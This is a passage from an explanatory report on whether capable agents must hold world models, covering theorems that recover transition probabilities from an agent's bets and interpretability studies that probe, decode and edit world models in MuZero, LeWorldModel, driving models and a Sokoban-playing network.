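A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot can either carry out a series of repair steps, each with the right result, or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its *failure rate* δ is the largest share of the achievable success that it loses on any goal:

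P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

For example, if the best possible agent would reach a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must reach it at least 60% of the time. The estimate P̂ of any transition probability P then satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.5, δ = 0 and n = 201, the error is at most 0.05. The table gives the limit for other agents, again with P = 0.5:

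| Sub-goals | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 2,001 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

So even an agent with a high failure rate must hold accurate information if it stays within that rate on long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. If P = 0.01, the error limit for a perfect agent on goals with 201 sub-goals is also about 0.01, so the estimate could be anywhere from near zero to nearly twice the true value. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with limited goals need not learn about unlikely transitions, which matters if the unlikely transition is an accident.

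### How a bet reveals a probability

The proof turns each transition probability into a bet. Suppose that a van blocks the delivery robot's alley with probability 0.3, independently on each trip. Someone sets the robot this goal: enter the alley ten times, and either meet a van at most k times or meet one more than k times. The robot has to commit itself to one of the two with its first action. It can't influence the vans, so it should pick whichever result is more likely:

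| k | At most k vans | More than k vans | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | More than 0 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 1 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More than 2 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most 3 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 4 |

The robot switches to "at most" at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3. With only ten tries, the estimate is rough, because the robot would switch at k = 3 for any probability between about 0.26 and 0.36. More tries narrow this range. Each try uses two sub-goals (entering the alley and getting the required result), and the opening commitment adds one to the total, so 100 tries use 201 sub-goals.

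A less competent robot may switch at the wrong place, but not by much. With δ = 0.5, it could bet on "more than 3", because a 0.35 chance of success is more than half of the best possible 0.65. It could also bet on "at most 2", but not on "more than 4" or "at most 1", which would succeed less than a fifth as often as their alternatives. It must therefore switch between k = 2 and k = 4, which gives an estimate between 0.2 and 0.4.

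The goals have no deadline, and the robot can always get back to the depot, so a slow return doesn't reduce its chance of success. The bet therefore depends only on that one probability. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and possible next state gives the whole transition function. Although the theorem assumes competence at every goal made up of at most n sub-goals, the proof uses only a small family of such bets.

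Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on recordings of random behavior, using longer recordings to make the agents more competent. None of the agents met the theorem's assumption, because each failed completely at some goals of every length. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. As the agents learned to handle longer goals, the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem would predict for agents that meet the assumption.

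### When every goal is one step away

The limit on the error is uninformative for n = 1, when the agent only pursues goals it must reach in the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover anything about the transition probabilities from such an agent. The agent only has to know which action is most likely to produce the desired state, and that action can be the same whether it works 90% of the time or 10%.

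A goal with several steps is different because the agent has to compare uncertain sequences of actions. The maintenance robot, for instance, can't choose between the repair and the engineer without some idea of how likely each is to work. This is consistent with Brooks's robots managing without a world model, as long as they react to what is in front of them and never have to choose between long courses of action.

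### Agents that act at random

The original theorem doesn't cover agents that choose actions partly at random, as many trained agents do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to these agents if δ is below one half. This condition is needed because an agent could toss a coin for every bet and succeed half the time. Even compared with an agent that always succeeds, its failure rate would be no more than one half, although its choices would reveal no world model.

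Below that limit, the agent has to favor the better bet when the two chances differ enough, and the value of k at which its preference changes gives the estimate. The guarantee is weaker than for agents that don't randomize. With 100 tries and P = 0.5, the largest error is about 0.09 for δ = 0.2 and 0.18 for δ = 0.49, compared with 0.06 and 0.07 in the original theorem. Cifuentes finds this reasonable and compares it to testing whether a number is prime, where the best-known randomized method relies on simpler mathematics than the deterministic one.

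Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough when the agent doesn't randomize. A goal such as "meet the van exactly three times in ten trips" can be met by any of 120 sequences, one for each order in which the vans could appear. Each simpler goal can be met by only two, such as one blocked trip or several clear trips in a row. With P = 0.3, the chance is 0.3 for one blocked trip, 0.34 for three clear trips in a row and 0.24 for four. A perfect robot therefore prefers three clear trips to one blocked trip, and one blocked trip to four clear ones. These two choices place P between 0.276 and 0.318, a narrower range than the ten-trip bets gave.

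### Hidden states and necessary memory

Richens and colleagues left open what happens when the agent can't observe the state. Cifuentes and Nayebi both answer this question, but they give the agent different kinds of goals and reach different conclusions.

In Cifuentes's version the agent receives only observations, but the goals still refer to the true states. Suppose the delivery robot's camera fails completely, and someone sets it the bet about ten trips into the alley. If it drives around at random for long enough, it will enter the alley ten times without knowing it. Only its opening bet matters, and that requires knowing the probability of a van. So the transition probabilities are still recoverable, even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes calls this "somewhat counterintuitive", since the robot can reach its goal without ever finding out that it has. The result might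 fail if the goals had deadlines, and it does fail if the goals refer to observations instead of true states, because a robot that sees nothing could then be perfect without knowing anything about the alley.

In Nayebi's setup, the agent's goals refer only to observations. The agent bets on whether a given sequence of actions will lead to certain observations. Nayebi proves that to bet well, it must remember any information that changes which bet is better. The theorems can't recover the environment's hidden states in general, because two environments with different hidden workings can produce the same observations.

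The depot provides an example. At 9:20 the robot's camera shows the same view on every morning, but the chance that the alley is blocked is 0.75 if the robot met the van at 9:00, and 0.3 if it has no recent information. Suppose it has to bet on what it will find there:

| | Correct after meeting the van | Correct with no recent information | Average loss, relative to the best bets |
|---|---|---|---|
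| Remembers the van, bets accordingly | 75% | 70% | 0% |
| Remembers nothing, always bets "blocked" | 75% | 30% | 29% |
| Remembers nothing, always bets "clear" | 25% | 70% | 33% |

Mixing the last two policies at random gives a loss between 29% and 33%. If both kinds of morning are equally common, any robot that loses less than 29% on average must therefore have an internal state that differs between the two kinds. Earlier work on belief states showed that such memory is enough for good decisions, and Nayebi's theorem shows that some form of it is also necessary for bets like these.

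These bets only show whether the agent treats a result as more or less likely than not, so an agent could make identical choices in two environments where the true chances were 0.6 and 0.9. To recover the probability, Nayebi offers the agent a choice between betting on the result and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. The robot without recent information should prefer a 40% lottery to a bet that the alley is blocked, but prefer that bet to a 20% lottery. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and a perfect agent, the typical error is at most 0.05. If the agent loses 1% on average, the typical error can be as high as 0.15.

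Nayebi's results require only good average performance, and they cover agents whose choices are partly random. Richens and colleagues' result requires a limit on the failure rate for every goal, which real agents probably exceed for some goals, as the agents in their experiment did. A theorem about averages comes closer to explaining why a world model could still be recovered from those agents. But its guarantee also holds only on average, so the estimates for particular transitions can still be badly wrong.

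Even a perfect agent may be unable to answer counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened if the driver who braked on ice and crashed had acted differently. Many different answers fit the same transition function, and the agent can choose perfectly without knowing any of them. The exception is an environment with no randomness, where the transition function determines the result of every action.

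### How little a single goal requires

These results all concern agents that accept many goals, but many trained systems have only one, such as a high score in a particular game. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much an optimal policy for one reward reveals about its environment. They object that the goals used by Richens and colleagues feel unnatural, and instead have the agent maximize its total reward for the states it visits.

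Suppose the environment has 20 states and five actions, and an observer knows nothing about its transition probabilities. More precisely, the observer treats every possible transition function as equally likely. A policy that assigns one action to each state is one of 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion. Harwood and colleagues prove that each of these policies is the best one in an equal share of the possible environments. The reason is symmetry. If one policy is best in some environment, then swapping the effects of the actions creates another environment in which a different policy is best. They also prove that ties are so rare that the calculation can ignore them. Learning which policy is best therefore rules out all but one 95-trillionth of the possibilities, which is worth

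20 × log₂ 5 ≈ 46 bits

In general, the policy carries a number of bits equal to the number of states times log₂ of the number of actions. This holds for any reward that differs between at least two states, and for every common way of adding up rewards. With 20 states and 5 actions, the full transition function has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free parameters, so the policy provides about one fortieth of a bit for each.

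For example, someone who sees the delivery robot make its original choice of the alley learns that a van blocks the alley less than half the time, but not that the probability is 0.3.

In the same way, the corridor robot's model could ignore the wallpaper while the only goal was to get out, but not once the goal could change. Harwood and colleagues assume a perfect policy with no memory and no randomness, in an environment it can fully observe. They leave near-optimal policies for later work and do not address what form an agent stores the 46 bits in.

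### Adapting to a changed environment

An agent may also have to cope with changes in its environment. Suppose roadworks keep changing how long the ring road takes, and the delivery robot learns the time each morning. The alley takes 4 minutes when clear and 16 when blocked, for an average of 7.6. A robot that always makes the better choice will take the ring road only on mornings when it takes less than 7.6 minutes. An observer who notices the ring-road time at which the robot switches routes can work out that the alley is blocked with probability (7.6 − 4) ÷ 12 = 0.3. The robot needs this probability to adapt to many such changes, though it did not need it for a single fixed task.

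Richens and Everitt proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that an agent that still makes good decisions after a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of whatever generates its data. This holds regardless of the agent's design or training.

Richens and colleagues compare the two results and conclude that coping with new environments requires more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose market stalls and parked vans tend to appear on the same mornings. To plan its deliveries, the robot only needs to know how often they appear together. If the city moves the market to another street, the robot also needs to know whether the stalls attract the vans or both have some other cause. A transition function can describe perfectly how often they appear together without identifying the cause, so a robot could meet every goal in the original town and still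 choose badly after the market moves.

### What the theorems say about the inside of an agent

Richens and colleagues write that there is no model-free path to general agents, and that training such an agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. They prove that these agents must have what this report calls an implicit world model. They don't show that a separate prediction component is necessary, or that training such a component directly is more efficient than model-free training that produces the same knowledge as a by-product. "Implicit world model" is a loose term, since *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even action policies can be viewed as containing one.

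The assumptions also leave out much of what makes real environments hard. They require every state to be reachable from every other, which isn't true for a robot that can fall down a stairwell and break. Recovering a model also takes a complete list of states, which nobody has for a city street or the internet. The 20-state environment has 2,000 probabilities to estimate. With 100 tries per bet, finding where an optimal agent switches takes about seven questions for each probability, or some 14,000 in total. Richens and colleagues hope that better algorithms will extract models from capable agents to make those agents safer, and their approach has the advantage of not requiring access to an agent's internal numbers. So far, they have demonstrated it only at this small scale.

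The recovered numbers also describe the environment, which may differ from what the agent "believes". An agent with accurate knowledge but poor planning would make bad bets, and the method would underestimate what it knows. Richens and colleagues show that their method can recover the agent's own beliefs, true or not, if the agent acts almost optimally according to them. But this assumes that the agent already has a model.

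The theorems also don't show that an agent simulates anything, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. Two robots could make exactly the same bets about the alley in different ways. One stores the number 0.3, repeatedly simulates ten trips, and counts the vans. The other looks up the answer in a table with the entries "k = 2: more than" and "k = 3: at most". The recovery method gives 0.3 for both, but the second robot never represents a trip or stores the number 0.3.

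A table like this is practical only for a small family of goals. According to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their length, so no agent could store a separate answer for each. An agent that handles them all needs a compact way to generate the answers, and one obvious way is to store the transition probabilities and calculate from them. This makes it more plausible that a very general agent has a real predictive model, but it doesn't prove it. A network might use many partial shortcuts, or spread the probabilities over its weights in a form nobody could recognize. Since both robots make the same choices, no set of questions about alley bets can tell them apart, and doing so would require examining their internal states.

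## Can imagined futures be read out of a trained world model?

Researchers can usually recover the present situation from inside a trained world model, and sometimes a recognizable picture of the next few predicted steps. They have had much less success recovering how the predicted future would differ from one action to another, which is what a planner needs. In some models this difference is hard to find because the prediction itself is wrong.

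### Decoders, probes, sparse features and edits

Suppose a delivery robot's world model simulates a trip down the alley, and a researcher wants to know whether the simulated state includes a van.

The researcher can look at the image a *decoder* produces from the latent state. But a decoder learns from typical images, so it may draw a typical alley when the latent state contains nothing definite about vans.

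A *probe* is a small model that predicts one chosen fact from the latent state. The researcher collects latent states from mornings when the van's position is known, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. A *linear* probe only multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, so it finds only information that the network stores in a simple form. For quantities such as speed, the usual score is

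R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) ÷ (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, a probe no better than a constant guess scores 0, and a worse one scores below zero.

A probe can only test for properties that researchers have thought of. *Sparse features* let them explore without choosing a property first. A *sparse autoencoder* learns a long list of directions, perhaps 4,096, and rewrites the network's internal numbers at each moment as a sum of only a few of them, perhaps 64. Researchers then compare the inputs that activate a given direction to see what they have in common. If the inputs are all images of vans, the direction is probably a van feature.

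These three methods show what information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers change the network's internal numbers, called an *activation edit*, and see how the output changes. For example, *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) adds a scaled vector to a video model's internal states and reliably shifts its judgment of physical plausibility. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) finds physical quantities in video generators that linear probes can read and that affect the generated video.

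### Probes that learn the answer themselves

A large enough probe could learn to find vans in raw camera pixels, but this would not show that the pixels represent vans. Similarly, a probe's high score on a latent state may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network has learned.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They studied probes that read a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the internal states of a language model called ELMo. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always be number 17, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those. Random tags follow no grammar, so the probe has to memorize them. The gap between the two scores is the probe's *selectivity*:

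| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network gains a tenth of a point on the real task, but it can memorize so well that its score is weak evidence about ELMo. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a probe with low selectivity may have exploited spurious features.

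Control tasks can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that scored 74% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective method compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper traces the contradiction to the assumption that the network's representation can't help a probe predict random labels. It can, because it contains the word's identity, and the probe can learn which random tag goes with each word.

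A good control therefore targets the shortcut a probe might rely on. Suppose vans usually park in the alley on market days, and the latent state encodes the day of the week. A probe could then predict vans from the day alone. To rule this out, the researcher can shuffle the van labels among mornings of the same weekday, train a second probe on the shuffled labels, and see whether the original does better. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control for language models. Its probes predict which states in a chain of reasoning will help the model answer. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. All 50 main probes beat controls trained on labels shuffled within each position.

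### Information that is readable but unused

Even a selective probe doesn't show that a world model's predictions depend on the information the probe recovers. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot finger pushing objects that look identical but differ in mass, stiffness and drag. They tested whether a linear probe could recover each property and, separately, whether the model's forecasts changed correctly when that property changed.

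How accurately probes could read drag from a model did not reliably indicate whether the model predicted drag's effects correctly. In one model, probes recovered drag much less accurately than the raw observations allowed, yet the predicted glide distance fell with increasing drag at almost exactly the right rate. In another, a probe read drag almost perfectly, but the model predicted that objects with more drag would glide further.

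The information a probe could read also depended on what the model was trained to predict. Models that received touch data as an input but were not trained to predict it encoded stiffness no better than chance. When Tan and colleagues trained models to predict touch, R² for stiffness rose to between 0.43 and 0.50.

A representation can be easy to predict without being informative about actions. *The Right Future for Action* (2026) compares three image encoders used in robotics. Future changes in VGGT's representation were by far the easiest to predict (R² of 0.40, against 0.15 and 0.13 for the other two), but its representation of the present was the least informative about the robot's actions (0.27, against 0.43 and 0.41).

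### Decoding MuZero's imagined games

MuZero is a hard case, because nothing in its training requires a latent state to contain enough information to redraw the board. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, added a decoder and trained it together with MuZero's other networks on two board games and three Atari games. The effect on playing strength was mixed:

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
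|---|---|---|
| Go (9×9 board), Elo rating | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku (five in a row), Elo rating | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout, points | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman, points | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong, points | 19.7 | 20.1 |

The version with a decoder led by 89 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 62% against the version without one, so adding a decoder need not make an agent play worse. But training on the decoder's errors also adjusted MuZero's other networks, which pushed the latent states to keep visual detail that an ordinary MuZero could discard. For the Atari games, Guei and colleagues gave these errors 25 times the weight they had in the board games, and also trained the model to make imagined states match encoded real ones. Their pictures therefore probably show more detail than anyone could recover from the original system.

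In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were accurate for the first few imagined steps and had blurred by step 20. They still stayed close to the real boards overall, even when the model imagined a whole game from the first move. In the Atari games, the decoded pictures stayed close to the real ones for about five steps and then deteriorated. Small moving objects, such as ghosts and balls, were affected most. Guei and colleagues suggest that this is because training runs the model forward only five steps. That can't be the whole explanation, since they trained the board-game models on five steps too. A board position is also much simpler to draw, and it follows exactly from the moves.

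The decoder failed to show the ball in Breakout even when reconstructing the current frame, before any prediction. An agent could hardly score 359 points without some information about the ball, so the fault is more likely in the decoder. The ball covers only a few pixels, and leaving it out adds little to the error over the whole image.

Guei and colleagues also decoded the positions from one of MuZero's Gomoku searches. Legal positions were clear, but positions were blurred if they came after an illegal move, such as placing a stone on an occupied point, or after someone had already won. These impossible positions did little harm, because MuZero's value estimates remained accurate for about ten imagined steps after the end of a game.

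The search can tolerate inaccurate states because it scores a move by the average value of all the imagined positions that follow it. If one value is 0.3 too high and another is 0.3 too low, the errors cancel in the average. Guei and colleagues found this effect in Go, where averages over 15 steps had much smaller errors than single values. In Pong, the errors tended to have the same sign, so averaging made no difference, but the errors stayed within a narrow range.

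This tolerance has limits. Larger searches improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, but performance in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. Accurate averages also don't help someone who wants to know what MuZero predicts will happen, since each imagined position may contain its own errors.

### Imagined states drift away from encoded ones

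de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, compared MuZero's encodings of real observations with its imagined states on a small task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They took a successful drive and encoded every real observation. They then encoded only the first one, and let the model imagine the rest from the same actions.

The imagined path should match the path of encoded states, but it repeatedly moved into a completely different region of the latent space across experiments. MuZero's training doesn't require the two to match, as long as both give the right values, rewards and policies. The layout of the encoded states largely reflected the car's position and speed, though MuZero had never trained on either, and situations were close together if the car could quickly get from one to the other.

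This drift makes it harder to read imagined futures. A researcher usually trains a probe on encoded real states, where the true answer is known, and may then apply it to imagined states that look nothing like them. If the probe fails, the imagined states may lack the information or hold it in a different form.

de Vries and colleagues tried two remedies: a penalty for the distance between imagined and encoded states, and a decoder. Both kept the paths closer together, the distance penalty more so. Both also helped the agent learn the car task faster, but neither helped in a pole-balancing task.

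The drifting states were still useful for control. In another test, the agents saw the real situation only at fixed intervals and relied on imagined states in between. All of them could still solve the car task with an interval of ten steps. One agent, trained with the distance penalty, could solve it with intervals of up to 200 steps, though this result comes from a single run.

### Do imagined actions have the right effects?

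*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) directly examines a model's predictions about the effects of actions. The first test uses TD-MPC2, a planning agent whose latent world model learns partly from rewards, on a task in which a simulated cheetah has to run. Probes read task-related quantities from the model's latent state. The model then runs forward on a given sequence of actions, and the test compares the probes' readings of the imagined result with what really happens.

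Across five published sizes of TD-MPC2, models with larger errors on this test tended to earn less total reward (rank correlation −0.90). The two rankings are exact opposites except for one pair of neighbors, and only 5 of the 120 possible orders fit this well or better. Errors in predicting reward were small and nearly the same for all five models. The largest model was among the best at predicting reward but had the worst errors about outcomes, and its performance collapsed. The five models share a training recipe and a single task, so they are weak evidence for a general rule.

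Training on rewards didn't guarantee that a model's imagined outcomes were accurate. LeWorldModel, which learns to predict video embeddings without rewards, had an error of 0.38, compared with 0.84 for the reward-trained TD-MPC2 on the same task, although the two models receive different kinds of input.

This test can't distinguish information that the latent state lacks from information that the model predicts wrongly. Vakalis therefore adds a stricter one with three checks:

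1. Can a probe read the present quantity, such as the cheetah's speed, from the encoding of a real situation?
2. When different actions start from the same situation, can a probe read the difference they make from encodings of the real results?
3. Does the same probe find the right difference in the results that the model imagines?

The third check counts only if the model passes the first two. These are the R² scores for predictions five steps ahead:

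| Model and task | Present state | Effects of actions, real results | Effects of actions, imagined results |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, cheetah (3 versions) | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.3 to −3.4 |
| PreJEPA, cheetah (5 versions) | passed | about 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| LeWorldModel, spinning an object with a finger (3 versions) | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

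On the cheetah task, LeWorldModel encodes the current speed in a form that can be read out, but its predictions of how actions will change that speed are far worse than predicting no change.

The model hasn't ignored the actions. Overall, its latent state changes in nearly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 to the real change, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the part of the change that concerns speed is almost unrelated to the real effect, and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. Vakalis describes this as a rotation of the task direction with excess gain. A simplified example with four actions shows how it produces such low scores:

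| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real change in speed | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Imagined change in speed | +2 | +2 | −2 | −2 |

The imagined changes contain no information about the real ones, since each imagined value occurs with a real increase as often as with a real decrease. Their squared errors add up to 20, whereas predicting no change would give 4, so R² is 1 − 20/4 = −4. In general, unrelated predictions that are g times as large as the real changes have an R² of −g². Values of g from 1.7 to 2.6 would give an R² between about −2.9 and −6.8, close to the scores in the first row of the previous table.

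A test that compared whole latent states would have missed this failure, because most of the change has nothing to do with speed. The failure is also compatible with LeWorldModel's good result on the first test. Suppose one action would bring the cheetah to 5.2 meters per second and another to 4.8, and the model predicts 4.9 and 5.1. Each prediction is off by only 0.3, but the model ranks the actions in the wrong order.

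PreJEPA, which predicts changes in the features of a fixed image encoder, failed more mildly, shrinking the effects of actions almost to zero instead of misdirecting them. On the finger task, one version of LeWorldModel failed severely, while the other two kept a little under half of the readable effect. So the severity can depend on the random starting weights alone.

There are reasons for caution about the cheetah result. Even from LeWorldModel's encodings of real outcomes, the probe recovered only a small part of the actions' effects. In addition, the probe learned from encodings of real states, and imagined states may store the same information differently, as they do in MuZero. Vakalis doesn't rule out that a more complex probe could find this information. But that would do little to help LeWorldModel's planner, which measures the distance between an imagined embedding and the encoded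 image of a goal, so both must store information in the same way.

Disagreement between models might warn of such errors. Across the five versions of PreJEPA, disagreement tracked prediction error fairly well for actions like a trained agent's (rank correlation 0.68) but not for random actions (0.03). Disagreement would therefore give a planner that searches widely the least warning about its most unusual plans.

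### Why the effects of actions can go missing

Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Actions from One State*, found a similar gap in versions of LeWorldModel that they trained on three other tasks:

| Task | Position, R² | Effects of actions, real results, R² | Effects of actions, imagined results, R² | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross two rooms | 0.99 | 0.47 | −0.10 | 86% |
| Push a block | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 92% |
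| Move a cube | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 66% |

They trace the problem to gaps in the training data, such as those left by drivers who always brake on ice. A recording shows only one action in each situation, so models that make completely different predictions about the alternatives can fit it equally well. Wu and colleagues prove, for a simplified linear model, that longer recordings don't help if the actions never vary within a situation. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) also concludes that current training objectives fail to produce faithful dynamics.

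Only the two-room task gives clear evidence of a fault in the predictions. In the other two tasks, the probe could hardly read the effects from real results either. The agent still reached 92% of its goals in the block task, where the probe scored near zero, so a model can be useful even when the probe can't read the effects from its predictions.

The remedy is to return the simulator to a recorded situation, try a second action, and train the model to predict the difference between the two results. This training used about a thousand such pairs and was combined with a second change that helps the latent state keep information about the previous moment. Together, they raised the imagined-effect score in the two-room task from −0.10 to 0.69, and success from 86% to 100%. But the second change alone also achieved 100% success, so better predictions of effects weren't necessary to reach it.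 In the cube task, success rose from 66% to 80%, while the score reached only 0.06. The method also requires returning to the same situation, which is easy in a simulator but much harder on a real street.

### Which part of the state to read

Some models represent one situation in several forms. For each camera image, DreamerV3 scores every possible value of each latent variable, converts the scores into probabilities, and randomly draws a value for each variable from those probabilities. It also keeps a running summary of the past. Vakalis tested six such forms in four DreamerV3 models trained with different loss settings, to see which forms let a probe recover the current values of task-relevant quantities.

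Only the raw scores passed in all four versions, while the probabilities passed in two. The randomly drawn state, the most likely state and the running summary never passed, and neither did the summary combined with the drawn state. Even averaging 1,024 draws was not enough to pass.

A single draw loses information. If the model gives a van a probability of 0.3, the drawn state will either contain a van or not. Raw scores do better than exact probabilities, possibly because they preserve differences between very unlikely values. Probabilities of 0.001 and 0.00001 are almost identical inputs to a linear probe, but the corresponding scores are far apart.

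Someone who examined only the drawn states, which Dreamer feeds into its next prediction, could wrongly conclude that the model had not registered the van. This experiment concerns only the present, and Vakalis didn't test whether Dreamer correctly predicts the effects of actions.

### Features inside driving models

Each probe so far tested for a quantity chosen in advance. In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead extracted sparse features from three models that predict traffic scenes and plan a car's path.

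A standard sparse feature is a single direction, which may be too simple to represent visual concepts. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) finds that video models spread information about motion over many dimensions. Tao and colleagues therefore group directions into blocks of four, so that a block might respond to cars in general while its four numbers vary with the particular car. They also let each block contribute to neighboring parts of the image, since roads and vehicles span many of them.

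The researchers compared the blocks with labels for 300 street images to find out what the blocks represent. The best blocks for cars, large vehicles, roads and traffic lights had an average overlap score (F1) of 0.35 with the labeled areas, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.24 for standard sparse autoencoders. Roads scored highest, at about 0.67. Simple readouts from all the blocks together could also classify relations, such as whether one car was ahead of another, with an average accuracy of about 72%, compared with 50% for guessing.

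Tao and colleagues then edited blocks in two scenes where one of the models, SimWAM, had planned a path that ended in a collision. In the first, they added a direction within a block that responds to the rear of cars. In the second, they removed the contribution of a block that responds to roads. Both edits slowed the car and prevented the collision in three runs with different random noise.

These edits show that the planned path depends on the edited activations, but they are weak evidence about what the blocks represent. The researchers chose the two scenes and searched for edits that worked in them. The changes were also large, about 10 times the size of the original activations in the first case and 2.5 times in the second. Changes that large might slow the car for reasons unrelated to how the model represents other vehicles.

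The features also mostly describe the present. SimWAM plans from the current camera image without generating future video, and the activations Tao and colleagues collected from it come from that image. Another model's activations came from generated future frames, but none of the labels described where a car would be later. Finding a feature for the car ahead therefore doesn't show that the model represents a predicted collision with it.

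### From a readable present to a readable future

The natural first check is whether a probe can read the present from the model's encodings of real observations. If it can't find a van in the encoding of a real alley, its failure to find one in an imagined alley is uninformative. But passing this check is only weak evidence that the probe can read imagined futures.

Even a correct reading of an imagined future can be misleading, because most things don't change from one moment to the next. Suppose a parked van stays for another minute 99% of the time. A model that copied its present state forward would let a probe predict the van's position a minute later with 99% accuracy. But the model would predict the same future for every action, so a robot could not use it to choose between the alley and the ring road. Only a test that varies the action, as Vakalis did, can detect this.

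## Do game-playing networks without an explicit model look ahead?

At least two of these networks look ahead, in the sense that they compute later moves and those moves affect the present choice. A network trained without a model to play the puzzle game Sokoban works out routes for its boxes before it pushes them. The chess network Leela uses information about its later moves when it picks its first. Researchers haven't shown that either network represents the full positions those moves would lead to.

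### Routes inside a Sokoban player

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there, and a single push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays on an 8×8 grid with four boxes and four targets.

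The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent design from 2019. Its internal state has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. It updates all three layers three times before every move, and each round of updates is called a *tick*. No part of it is trained to predict the next state. After 250 million moves of training, it solved 97.3% of new levels. It solves more of the harder levels if it is made to stand still for a few steps first, which suggests planning but could have another cause.

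Bush and colleagues therefore looked for the plan itself. They guessed that the network would store two facts about the future for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values, the four directions and "never". The researchers trained linear probes to read them from the network's state, and trained the same kind of probe on the board itself for comparison. These are the scores (F1) for the four directions, using the network's second layer:

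| What the probe receives | Agent's steps | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Network state, one square | 0.82 to 0.83 | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Board, one square | 0 to 0.23 | 0 to 0.31 |
| Network state, 3×3 squares | 0.86 to 0.87 | 0.93 to 0.94 |
| Board, 3×3 squares | 0.33 to 0.35 | 0.40 to 0.42 |

A single square's numbers are nearly as informative as a 3×3 patch, so the network stores each forecast at the square it concerns.

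When the forecasts are drawn on the board as arrows, they tend to form connected routes from boxes to targets, often complete within the first few moves. The researchers also read the forecasts after each tick and watched the routes form. Some grew forwards from a box, some backwards from a target, and several could grow at once. In some levels, two boxes at first had routes to the same target, and then one route changed to a different target. In others, the first route was short but impossible, because the agent couldn't get behind the box to push it, and a longer route replaced it. Bush and colleagues chose these examples by hand, but across 1,000 games in which the agent had to stand still for five steps, the probes' forecasts also became more accurate on average over the 15 extra ticks.

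### Changing the route, and time to think

To test whether the network follows these routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one. The agent normally takes the short path. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to each square of the short path, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. In another 200 levels, they did the same with a short and a long route for a box. An edit counted as a success only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long way. As a control, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size:

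| Edited layer | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors sometimes work too, presumably because any disturbance to the short route can send the agent along the long one, but the probe vectors work much more often. They also mark only the start of the long route, and in the published examples the network then forecasts the rest.

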